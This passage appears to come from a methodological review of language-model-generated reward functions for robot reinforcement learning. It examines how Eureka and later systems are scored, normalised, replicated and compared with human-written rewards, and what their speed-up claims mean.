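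*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that language models will replace manual reward design for groups of cooperating agents. It reports no results, but outlines an experiment that would compare rewards from a language model with rewards from published baselines. It proposes two controls for contamination that also work with closed models. The first is to include new variants of each environment that do not appear in public datasets. The second is to ask the model detailed questions about the environment to confirm that the model does not already know it.

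Su and colleagues list two further problems that such an experiment should address. Expert rewards from older publications may be poor, so they would ask specialists to check them. A task description may also give the model more information than the expert reward code contains, so they would try to measure the information in each. Yet elsewhere in the paper they attribute Eureka's success to an understanding of the task descriptions and not to having seen similar tasks. The Eureka study does not establish this, and their proposed controls would have to test it.

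New variants are the stronger of the two controls. A model that learned from reworded versions of an environment's code may still fail questions about that environment. A variant can change what counts as success, so that an old reward trains the wrong behaviour. Because the shipped reward would no longer fit the task, experts would also have to write a new one, with the same description and search budget as the model. Eureka's pen-spinning demonstration used a new task of this kind, but had no human-written reward for comparison.

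## Does the choice of score decide the winner?

A new task with no published reward would prevent copying, but researchers would still have to choose how to score the trained policies, and that choice can change the winner. Suppose one simulated runner moves at 5.0 metres per second with an effort penalty of 0.5 per step, and another moves at 5.5 with a penalty of 1.5. The second wins if the score is distance, but the first wins if the score is speed minus the effort penalty, by 4.5 per step to 4.0.

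### What each score counts

| Score | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success on at least one step | Meta-World | Whether the robot maintains the result |
| Share of steps in a successful state | Assistax | How the robot behaves on the other steps |
| Successes in a row | Turning an object in the hand, Isaac Gym | How the hand holds the object |
| Distance or speed | Running tasks | Effort and gait |
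| Return (total reward) under the human-written reward | HumanoidBench | Anything the reward's author left out |
| Human ratings or preferences | Videos of a running humanoid | Anything viewers can't see, such as force |

On Meta-World, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts an episode as a success if the benchmark's success flag is on for at least one of its 500 steps. An arm that pushes an object onto the target and then past it succeeds under this rule, but would fail if only the last step counted. Meta-World's human-written reward gives up to 10 points at every step, so it also encourages the agent to stay at the goal, which the score does not credit.

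The study uses a stricter score on Assistax, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm helps a person with tasks such as feeding and tooth brushing. This score is the share of steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition.

Scoring policies by their return under the human-written reward favours that reward, because its own policies were trained to maximise that return. A generated reward can still win if it is easier to learn from. On HumanoidBench, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses the human-written reward to rank candidates in its supervised searches, but not to calculate the final score. That score is the robot's average forward speed as a fraction of 1 metre per second. For the crawling task, the paper multiplies this by the share of steps the robot spends inside the tunnel.

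A score can also leave out most of the task. In the official description of Kettle, the robot has to pour water from the kettle into the bucket, but the success test that Ma and colleagues used only checks whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. The 91% success rate after one round of revision therefore measures how often the spout got that close, not how often the robot could have poured the water.

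### How the human-normalised score works

The Isaac Gym tasks have scores in different units, such as time balanced, distance and number of successes. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues divide a method's gain over the sparse reward by the size of the human-written reward's gain:

human-normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

The table applies this formula to three invented tasks.

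| Task | Sparse | Human | Method | Method's lead over human | Human-normalised score | After limiting to 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The method's lead over the human-written reward is larger on task B, but its normalised score is almost four times as high on task A. The formula divides by the human-written reward's gain over the sparse one, which is only 0.05 on task A. The highest scores can therefore come from tasks where the human-written reward barely helped.

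This probably explains the score of 11.98 for opening a drawer. The benchmark score on that task is 1 if the drawer is open far enough and 0 otherwise, so two average scores can't differ by more than 1. For the normalised score to reach 11.98, the average score with the human-written reward must have been within 1/11.98, or about 0.08, of the average with the sparse reward.

Task C has a different problem. Its human-written reward does worse than the sparse one, and the absolute value in the formula makes that negative difference positive. The generated reward doubles the human-written reward's success rate but scores 1, which normally means the two are equal. On such tasks, the formula understates the generated reward's advantage.

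### What the 52% means

Ma and colleagues limit each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The human-written reward usually scores 1, so a win can add up to 2 points but a loss can subtract only 1. A method that scored 3 on one task and 0 on another would average 1.5, which looks like a 50% improvement over the expert.

The 52% figure comes from an average of 1.52. After limiting, the generated rewards' gain over the sparse reward averaged 1.52 times the human-written rewards' gain. This does not mean that success rates rose by 52% or that the robots ran 52% faster.

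Very different results could produce almost the same average. If eight tasks reached the upper limit of 3 and the other 21 exactly matched the human-written reward, the average would be (8 × 3 + 21 × 1) / 29 = 1.55, a 55% improvement. If those eight scores were all above 5 before limiting, the improvement would be 28% with an upper limit of 2 and 110% with an upper limit of 5. The 52% is therefore weak evidence of how large the advantage is, even if every training run was sound.

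### Other ways to combine tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. Researchers often divided each score by that of the standard algorithm PPO, and a few games with very high ratios then dominated the average. The paper recommends scaling each game's scores by the game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. Success rates already run from 0 to 1, so they don't need a human-written reward to set the scale.

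They also recommend several summaries that are less sensitive to extreme results:

- The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of runs and averages the rest.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other, averaged over tasks. It ignores the size of the win.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, with no credit for exceeding it.
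- A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

In the example with eight tasks at the upper limit, the mean is 1.55, the interquartile mean is about 1.1 and the median is 1. The same results could therefore be reported as a 55% improvement, an improvement of about 10% or no improvement. The median can also hide failures, because a method can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median and the interquartile mean ranked algorithms differently on a large set of Atari games.

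Ma and colleagues reported the mean, median, interquartile mean and probability of improvement for the 20 bimanual tasks, and Eureka was ahead on all four measures. Its overall lead on those tasks therefore doesn't depend on which average is used, although the 52% does depend on how they normalised and limited the scores.

### Taking the best of ten checkpoints

A policy can get worse as training continues, so researchers must decide which version to score. Eureka uses the highest score from ten checkpoints. It does this for both model-written and expert-written rewards, but the rule still favours rewards with unsteady training curves.

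For example, suppose that one reward trains policies whose success rate averages 60% across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Scored by its best checkpoint, the first reward gets about 68% and the second about 78%, even though the second is worse on average. Neighbouring checkpoints in a real run are usually similar, so the effect is probably smaller.

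Scores may vary between checkpoints partly because the policy changes and partly because of luck in the test episodes. Someone could save and use the best checkpoint if its policy is really better, but if its score is due to luck, the score overstates what the policy can do. Ma and colleagues averaged scores over many copies of each environment, which should reduce the effect of luck.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how far performance has fallen by a given point in training:

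degradation = (best − current) / (best − min(current, mean))

Here, "best" and "mean" refer to all the policies so far. The measure is 0 if the current policy is the best yet and 1 if it is at or below the mean.

One of the training logs Ma and colleagues print shows how much the choice of score can matter. The task is CatchUnderarm, in which one robot hand passes an object to the other, and the reward is the human-written one. The success rate averaged 8% over the run, with a peak of 33%, but was 3% at the last checkpoint listed. The degradation, using success rates, is therefore (0.33 − 0.03) / (0.33 − 0.03) = 1, the highest possible value. The run's score would be 11 times as high if it were based on the best policy instead of the last one.

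In this case, the best-checkpoint rule helped the human-written reward. It probably helped the generated rewards more on the bimanual tasks overall, since their average training curve was less smooth, but we can't tell by how much without the scores at every checkpoint.

Scoring only the last policy has the opposite problem, because it can miss a good policy from earlier in the run. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven standard control tasks with 30 random seeds each, and estimated each policy's true performance from 500 fixed starting states. They found that common ways of choosing a policy, including taking the last one, can select one that performs much worse than the best. They recommend choosing the policy by its performance in separate test episodes, within a limit on computation. A comparison of rewards could do this for each reward, then report the chosen policy's score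 on a further set of episodes, so that luck in the first set does not raise the result.

Mixing scoring rules is worse than using one imperfect rule for every method. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined CURL and DER, two algorithms for learning Atari games from little play. CURL's published scores, which appeared better than DER's, came from a rule that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL's published results. The same kind of error could arise when a study of generated rewards takes its human-written baseline from another paper, as Liu and colleagues did for MLREF.

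### Retraining a reward is not repeating the search

Eureka's confidence intervals on the bimanual tasks come from retraining policies with its final rewards, so they leave out chance variation in the reward search, which can be larger than the variation between training runs.

Suppose that the final rewards from different searches have true average success rates with a standard deviation of q, and that training runs under one reward have a standard deviation of s. The average of five runs then has a standard deviation of

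- s/√5 if we repeat only the training
- √(q² + s²/5) if we repeat the search and the training.

If q and s are both 10 percentage points, these are 4.5 and 11.0 points. More training runs reduce the first number but can't bring the second below 10. Averaging over 20 tasks reduces them to 1.0 and 2.4 points, but the interval from retraining alone would still be less than half as wide as it should be.

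Eureka keeps the best result from five searches, so its final result is probably more stable than that of a single search. Measuring that stability would require repeating the whole set of five.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* instead treats each complete search as one observation. It runs ten searches per method and task on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and five on Assistax and HumanoidBench. This takes a lot of compute, because most of the methods train 40 policies per search, or 400 for ten searches on one task. But its intervals reflect random variation in both the search and the training.

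Intervals can also mislead when there are very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that with only three runs per task, a standard method, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task, gave intervals that were too narrow. Lee and colleagues used three seeds per task to compare RDA with the human-written rewards. Having so few seeds is unlikely to explain RDA's large lead on HumanoidBench by itself, but it could easily explain its 3-point lead over Eureka on ManiSkill.

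### When people judged the running humanoid

Even a precise score is of little use if it measures the wrong behaviour. The benchmark score on Isaac Gym's Humanoid task counts only forward progress. Ma and colleagues compared it with a person's judgement in an experiment that replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with plain-language comments. The search in that experiment generated one reward per round instead of 16.

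The first policy moved by jumping forward from a squat. After the person asked for running, the next policy alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, in what the person called a duck walk. When the person asked for upright running, the robot hopped forward on one foot. The next reward discouraged hopping but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, so the person asked to restore the penalty. All of these gaits moved the robot forward, so the benchmark score alone would not have shown what was wrong with them.

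Twenty students with varying experience of reinforcement learning then watched the final policy from this process and the best one from the ordinary search, in random order. Most of them preferred the slower gait shaped by human feedback.

This is good evidence that the fastest policy was not the one most people preferred. But all 20 students compared the same two policies, so the result may not hold for other policies or tasks. Both policies also came from generated rewards, so the study doesn't show whether viewers would have preferred either gait to one trained with the human-written reward.

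### When high scores come from unnatural movement

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a broader study of human judgement. Two of its authors rated 257 clips of trained policies on a five-point scale for completion (whether the robot achieved the task). They also rated most clips for naturalness (whether the robot achieved the task in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip.

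The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score for the same episode. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the score rank the clips in the same order. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
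| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On Meta-World, people can usually see whether an object has reached its target, and their ratings agree well with the benchmark score. On Assistax, they often could not see whether the tool was touching the person, which may explain why their ratings were higher than the score. The low agreement on Assistax may be due to the limits of video as much as to a fault in the score.

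HumanoidBench shows the opposite pattern, with human ratings well below the benchmark score. In this part of the study, that score was the return under the human-written reward, not the average speed used to compare methods, so the correlation of 0.26 measures how well the human-written reward agrees with the raters. The raters also gave most clips very low ratings, and such limited variation can reduce a correlation.

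Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies scored above 75% on the human-written reward's scale, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs while walking or crawling. However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. A high score therefore did not guarantee a natural gait, but these ratings don't show that raising the score made the gait worse.

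The researchers also wrote two simple control programs by hand to check whether the strange movement was only a side effect of reinforcement learning. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned returns similar to those of the high-scoring learned policies. The human-written reward combines posture, speed and low effort, and a robot can apparently earn a high total without walking or crawling normally. A score based on average forward speed would probably be low for the robot rocking in place, but not necessarily for the one hopping while facing backwards.

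Unnatural movement can also be dangerous. In Assistax's itch-scratching task, one policy scored well under the human-written reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences. A person watching the video could easily miss such a force, so evaluators would need to combine human ratings with physical measurements.

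Using a model as the judge does not solve the problem. For high-scoring policies, the study found that completion ratings from Claude Opus 5 differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. This is a reason to be cautious about the alignment grades that Lee and colleagues obtained from GPT-4.1, although they used a different model and different tasks.

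The human study is small, and its two raters were authors who knew its purpose. Their ratings overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their rank correlation was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so they did not fully agree on what natural movement looks like. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, walking and crawling, and the interval for its correlation does not account for how other tasks might differ. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the share of unnatural clips does not show how often unnatural movement occurs.

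Every learned policy in the clips came from a reward search, and none was trained directly on the human-written reward. The ratings therefore can't show whether generated rewards lead to less natural behaviour than human-written ones. Lee and colleagues did compare the two, but they used a language model as the judge.

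## Which results survive when others rerun the methods under equal conditions?

In most of the results so far, researchers tested their own systems against baselines they chose. Three studies from outside the Eureka team offer a check, because they run Eureka or similar methods on new code. Each also introduces its own method, so none is fully neutral.

### What the three studies compared

Published systems differ in their code, language model and learner, and any of these could explain a gap between two published scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deals with this by describing each system as a list of settings for one shared program, so two systems that select rewards in the same way run the same selection code.

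The study compares six published systems on 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all systems used the same learner within each benchmark. Each policy-training run lasted a million steps, except on Assistax, where it lasted 20 million.

Giving the systems equal budgets meant changing most of them:

| System | Published search, rounds × candidates | Search in the rerun | Policy-training runs in the rerun |
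|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 5 × 16 | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| R* | 5 × 16 | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| REvolve | 7 × 16 | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| RF-Agent | 11 × 8 | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| RDA | 5 × 4 | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| CARD | 3 × 1 | 5 × 1 | 4 |

Four systems therefore had half their usual number of candidates or less, while RDA had twice as many.

Wang and colleagues tested the general approach instead of a particular system. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write rewards for nine grid worlds and four MuJoCo tasks. They trained policies with PPO, usually with ten random seeds, under five conditions:

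- the task's own reward, with no shaping added
- a generated reward from a single attempt
- a generated reward that the model revised up to three times after short trial runs
- a hand-written reward with tuned bonuses
- random network distillation (RND), a curiosity method. One neural network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed one, and the agent earns a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, which happens mostly in unfamiliar states.

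Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, compared Isaac Lab's original rewards with those from Eureka and from their own system, LEARN-Opt, on five of Eureka's tasks. They used NVIDIA's version of Eureka for Isaac Lab because NVIDIA no longer supports Isaac Gym. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the newer simulator as the natural successor to Isaac Gym. LEARN-Opt's search is unsupervised because it works from a written description of the task and devises its own test of success.

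The language model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. Eureka ran ten searches of 40 candidate rewards on each task. That made 400 candidates per task, as many as in the original study. Cardenoso and Caarls then retrained policies with the winning reward from each search, using four new seeds.

### Generated rewards against human-written ones

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares the six published systems with two of its own. None of the eight trains a policy on the human-written reward, so the comparison does not test whether generated rewards beat human-written ones. The introduction says that generated rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", but it bases this claim on earlier papers.

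Adding the human-written reward would have taken little extra compute. Each system needed 180 searches to cover all the tasks and seeds, and each search took 40 policy-training runs, for a total of 7,200 runs. Training once with the human-written reward for each task and seed would have added 180 runs.

Cardenoso and Caarls made this comparison. The table shows the average score over the four new seeds, first for a typical search and then for the best of the ten.

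| Task and score | Human-written | Eureka, average search | Eureka, best search | LEARN-Opt, average search | LEARN-Opt, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
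| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Franka-cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search scored lower than the human-written reward on all five tasks, whichever system ran it. The best of ten Eureka searches beat the human-written reward on four tasks. Selection bias may explain some of these wins, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best search by its score on the same four seeds used for the comparison. On Humanoid, where scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 between seeds, picking the best of ten equally good rewards would raise the score by about 0.46 by chance, and Eureka's lead is 0.11.

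In the original study, Ma and colleagues reported the best of five searches rather than the average, which may help explain why Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on these tasks. A single search could produce a worse reward than the one that came with the task.

The choice of language model could also explain the poor averages. Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder, and with almost all of them, the average search still did worse than the human-written rewards. But they did not test Eureka with those models, and Claude Opus 5 is much newer than any of them.

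The results from Wang and colleagues are mixed. The table shows eight of their 13 tasks. Values are success rates in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give the total reward per episode.

| Task | No shaping | Generated, one attempt | Generated, revised | Hand-written | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
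| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

The revised rewards averaged higher than the hand-written ones on seven of the 13 tasks and lower on the other six, mostly by small margins. Wang and colleagues say their results do not show that generated rewards are better than hand-written ones in general, and none of their 12 main statistical tests compares the two.

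The large exception is KeyCorridor, a grid world in which the agent must find its way through a corridor. Agents trained with the revised rewards succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 29% for the hand-written reward. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same method again in five smaller experiments, with three to five seeds each, the success rates were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. All five are above 29%, so the advantage may well be real, but it is probably much smaller than the headline result suggests.

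On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the "no shaping" condition uses Gymnasium's built-in shaped reward, so these two rows compare generated rewards with a human-written one. Rewards generated in a single attempt had slightly higher averages, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues also ran the equal-training control that the larger studies lacked, training policies without shaping for as many episodes as the whole reward search used, including its trial runs. The extra training hardly helped on the grid worlds, where success reached only 4.7% on the larger DoorKey grid and 12.9% on KeyCorridor.

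On Hopper, training longer with the shipped reward worked better than using episodes to search for a better one. Extending training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes under the shipped reward raised the return from 453 to 882. An earlier version of the revision method reached only 525 with the same 1,600 episodes in total.

### Does revision help more than extra attempts?

Eureka's original test compared revising rewards with generating them independently, but only up to 32 candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* extends the comparison to 80. It ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks and varied only how the candidates were divided into rounds, from 80 rounds of one candidate to a single round of 80, in which the model writes every reward without seeing any results.

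The study first compared the arrangements after 16 candidate rewards each. Writing all 16 at once and revising along the way showed no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. But six of those seven were already close to their maximum score under the published systems, so no arrangement could have gained much on them. Only four tasks left clear room for improvement, and on three of them (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object) writing all the rewards in a single round did worst.

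With 80 candidates, the advantage of revision disappeared. A single round of 80 scored 0.01 higher on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) than five rounds of 16, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.02. On the three hardest tasks, the single round led by 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This goes against the original finding that revision is indispensable, at least for these tasks and this model.

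The scores in this test come from the search itself, without retraining, so luck inflates them. It may inflate the scores of independent attempts more, if those attempts vary more than revisions of one reward do. Claude Opus 5 may also need less feedback than GPT-4 did, either because it writes better code or because its training data included Meta-World.

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, rewards that the model revised gave better results than rewards it wrote in a single attempt. For the revised rewards, the model received both feedback from trial runs and a list of common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step. Either addition could explain the better results.

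To separate the two, they removed parts of the revision prompt. When the model received only the numbers from each trial run, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on the larger DoorKey grid and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they restored the list of mistakes but not the diagnosis of what had gone wrong, success recovered to 87.6% and 70.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general advice that the model could have had from the start.

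Their prompt-matched test gives the model that advice from the start. Both conditions use the same full description of the environment, design advice, initial generated reward and training seed. They differ only in whether the model can revise the reward after seeing trial runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over ten seeds.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Revised | Difference | 95% interval |
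|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

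Better instructions alone raised the success rate of Haiku's single attempts by about 21 percentage points over the main experiment on both tasks. The effect of revision is much less certain, and none of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Revision may still have had an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, it helped on four seeds and changed nothing on the other six. Wang and colleagues used a test that calculates how often differences of this size would all point the same way by chance. With four differences, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, and correcting for six tests raises it to 0.75, so the result could not have been significant however large the four improvements were. A test with more seeds might well find a benefit.

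Selecting the best of several attempts was a strong alternative to diagnosis. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two rewards, kept the better one, had the model revise it twice and chose the best result. The model received the scores but no diagnosis. This small population search used the same number of model calls and training episodes as their own diagnosis-based method. The search succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey, against 94.6% for their method, and 61.7% of the time on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically clear, so their diagnoses had no demonstrated advantage over selection.

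### Which systems and design choices did best?

REvolve was the strongest of the six published systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. It came first on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. REvolve keeps separate groups of rewards, called islands, and makes new candidates by changing or combining rewards within a group. It led even though the equal budget cut its candidates from 112 to 40 and its islands from 13 to 3.

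No other system consistently beat another by a clear margin. The study calls a difference clear when the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This test is strict, so it may have missed some real differences. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth of the training steps.

The study then tested 30 individual design choices, some from published systems and some new. The source-code test described earlier was one of them. The researchers switched each choice on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever that made sense. Only four choices clearly helped:

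- **Peak checkpoint:** keep the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own generated reward, instead of the last one.
- **Summarised feedback:** give the model a summary of the results.
- **Task success as the ranking score:** choose between candidates by how often their policies complete the task.
- **Four turns of history:** show the model the last four turns of the search.

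Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would expect about one to look helpful by chance, since 2.5% of 95% intervals would lie entirely above zero. So one of the four results may be due to chance. Ranking by task success is the least surprising of the four, because the final comparison on most of these tasks also measures success.

Feedback on the separate terms of a reward was not among the four, although Eureka did much worse without it in Ma and colleagues' original test. Both results can be right, because that test used harder tasks and an older model. But the disagreement suggests that a design choice that helps in one paper may not help elsewhere.

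### What each study did for its own method

Researchers who propose a new method usually spend more effort on it than on the baselines. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces two methods, the unsupervised ERA-U and the supervised ERA-S. The researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, but they did not tune the published systems this way.

Most of the configurations used 24 to 30 policy-training runs per search. The researchers stopped after the last one, which used the full 40 and scored 0.21 higher than RDA on the four tasks. That configuration differs from RDA in five ways. The model writes an explanation of its design before the code, and the search uses the peak checkpoint. The model that judges each policy receives the robot's measured states as well as images, and rates progress on a continuous scale. A new reward replaces the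 current best only if it does better. ERA-S is identical to this configuration, except that it ranks candidates by the human-written reward or the benchmark's success test.

It is hard to tell which changes mattered because the final version added the peak checkpoint, removed early stopping and used about three times as many training steps, all at the same time. Before these changes, a configuration close to the final one was only 0.01 ahead of RDA.

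Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The ranking compares every search by one method with every search by another on the same task and counts wins, regardless of margin. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U of RDA.

Because the researchers had tuned ERA-U on four of these tasks, they repeated the ranking without them, and then without all seven tasks they had used during development. The order at the top stayed the same. This is good evidence that the recipes were not just fitted to a few tasks, but four of the 14 remaining tasks (Hopper, Reacher and two window tasks) had been part of the test of design choices, which also favoured the peak checkpoint. The published systems already scored close to the maximum on at least six of the 14. The strongest evidence comes from Assistax and HumanoidBench, which were not used for tuning and used different learners.

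A lack of tuning can greatly lower a baseline's score, as it did for RND, the curiosity baseline used by Wang and colleagues. One coefficient sets the size of RND's curiosity bonus relative to the task's reward. In the main experiment, they set it to 0.1 for every task, and RND succeeded only 13.2% of the time on the small DoorKey grid. A coefficient of 0.01, which they tried later, raised success to 100%. On the larger grid, none of the three values they tried raised success above 1%. They ran this check on only two of the 13 tasks, so RND's scores on the other 11 may also be too low.

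Cardenoso and Caarls gave Eureka and LEARN-Opt different information. Eureka's model received part of the environment's source code, while LEARN-Opt's model received descriptions that the researchers had written from Gymnasium's documentation and the source code. LEARN-Opt's clearest win was on Franka-cabinet, where a robot arm opens a drawer. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on this task to a mismatch between the task instruction and the code it received. LEARN-Opt may therefore have won because it had a better description of the task, not because it searched better. A test that gives both systems the same description could settle this.

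Researchers promoting a method have little reason to exaggerate results that count against it, so those results are easier to trust. For example, Cardenoso and Caarls report that an average run of LEARN-Opt did worse than the human-written rewards, and Wang and colleagues report that a simpler search did at least as well as their own method.

### Where the studies agree

All three studies support making several attempts and selecting the best. Cardenoso and Caarls beat the human-written rewards only with the best of ten searches, and selecting the best of several rewards was competitive in the other two studies. More complicated ways of revising a reward helped less consistently.

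The scores can't be compared across the studies. Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper appear in two of them, but in different versions and with different amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores a HalfCheetah policy by the distance it covers, while Wang and colleagues use the total reward. Results were better with Opus 5 and worse with gpt-4.1-nano, which suggests that the model matters, but the studies also used different tasks and baselines.

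None of the three studies reran the two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands, which make up most of the tasks behind Eureka's headline claim.

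## What is established about speed-ups in robotics?

A generated reward that trained no better policies than an expert's could still be worth having if it saved time. Papers on robot learning often claim such a saving, but "faster" can mean four different things:

1. The policy needs fewer training steps under the final reward, leaving out the search that produced it.
2. The search and the final training together take fewer steps than training with the human-written reward.
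3. The work finishes sooner by the clock, which also depends on how many processors run at once.
4. A person spends fewer hours designing the reward.

A search that saves time by finishing overnight on a large machine can still use far more computing than the human-written reward would have needed.

### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a task takes 100 million steps of training with the human-written reward, and a generated reward halves this to 50 million. If the search trained 80 policies for 100 million steps each, it used 8 billion steps. Each later training run saves 50 million, so someone would have to train with the new reward 160 times to recover the cost. In general,

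training runs to break even = S / (H − G)

where S is the number of steps in the search, and H and G are the steps in one final run with the human-written and the generated reward. The table keeps H at 100 million and G at 50 million and varies the search.

| Search | Steps in the search | Final runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80 runs of 100 million steps | 8 billion | 160 |
| 80 runs of 50 million steps | 4 billion | 80 |
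| 400 runs of 100 million steps | 40 billion | 800 |
| 4 runs of 100 million steps | 400 million | 8 |
| 20 runs of 1.9 million steps | 38 million | 1 |

The third row has as many runs as Eureka's five searches per task, and the fourth has as many as CARD used in the rerun on shared code. The last row shows how much a search can save by testing candidates in short runs. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a robot hand, with trial runs of 150 million steps and final runs of 8 billion. A search of 20 candidates took 3 billion steps, less than half of one final run. The risk, as with MLREF, is that a reward chosen from short runs does worse in a long one.

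The calculation assumes that developing the human-written reward took no training runs. That is reasonable for a reward that comes with a benchmark, but on a new task the expert has to experiment too. If the expert did 20 full-length training runs, the break-even point in the first row would fall from 160 runs to 120.

It also assumes that both rewards eventually produce an equally good policy. If the human-written reward never does, as in the printed training log for Kettle, more training won't close the gap, and the search may be worth running even for a single policy. Otherwise, the search is worthwhile only if the reward keeps working when people reuse it. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards changed with the learner, so 160 successful reuses can't be assumed.

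### Eureka's training curves and computing cost

In the Eureka study, Ma and colleagues report that their generated rewards had better sample efficiency than all the baselines, meaning that policies reached a given level of success with less training. Their evidence for this is a single set of curves, averaged over the 20 bimanual tasks, and they give no speed-up factor.

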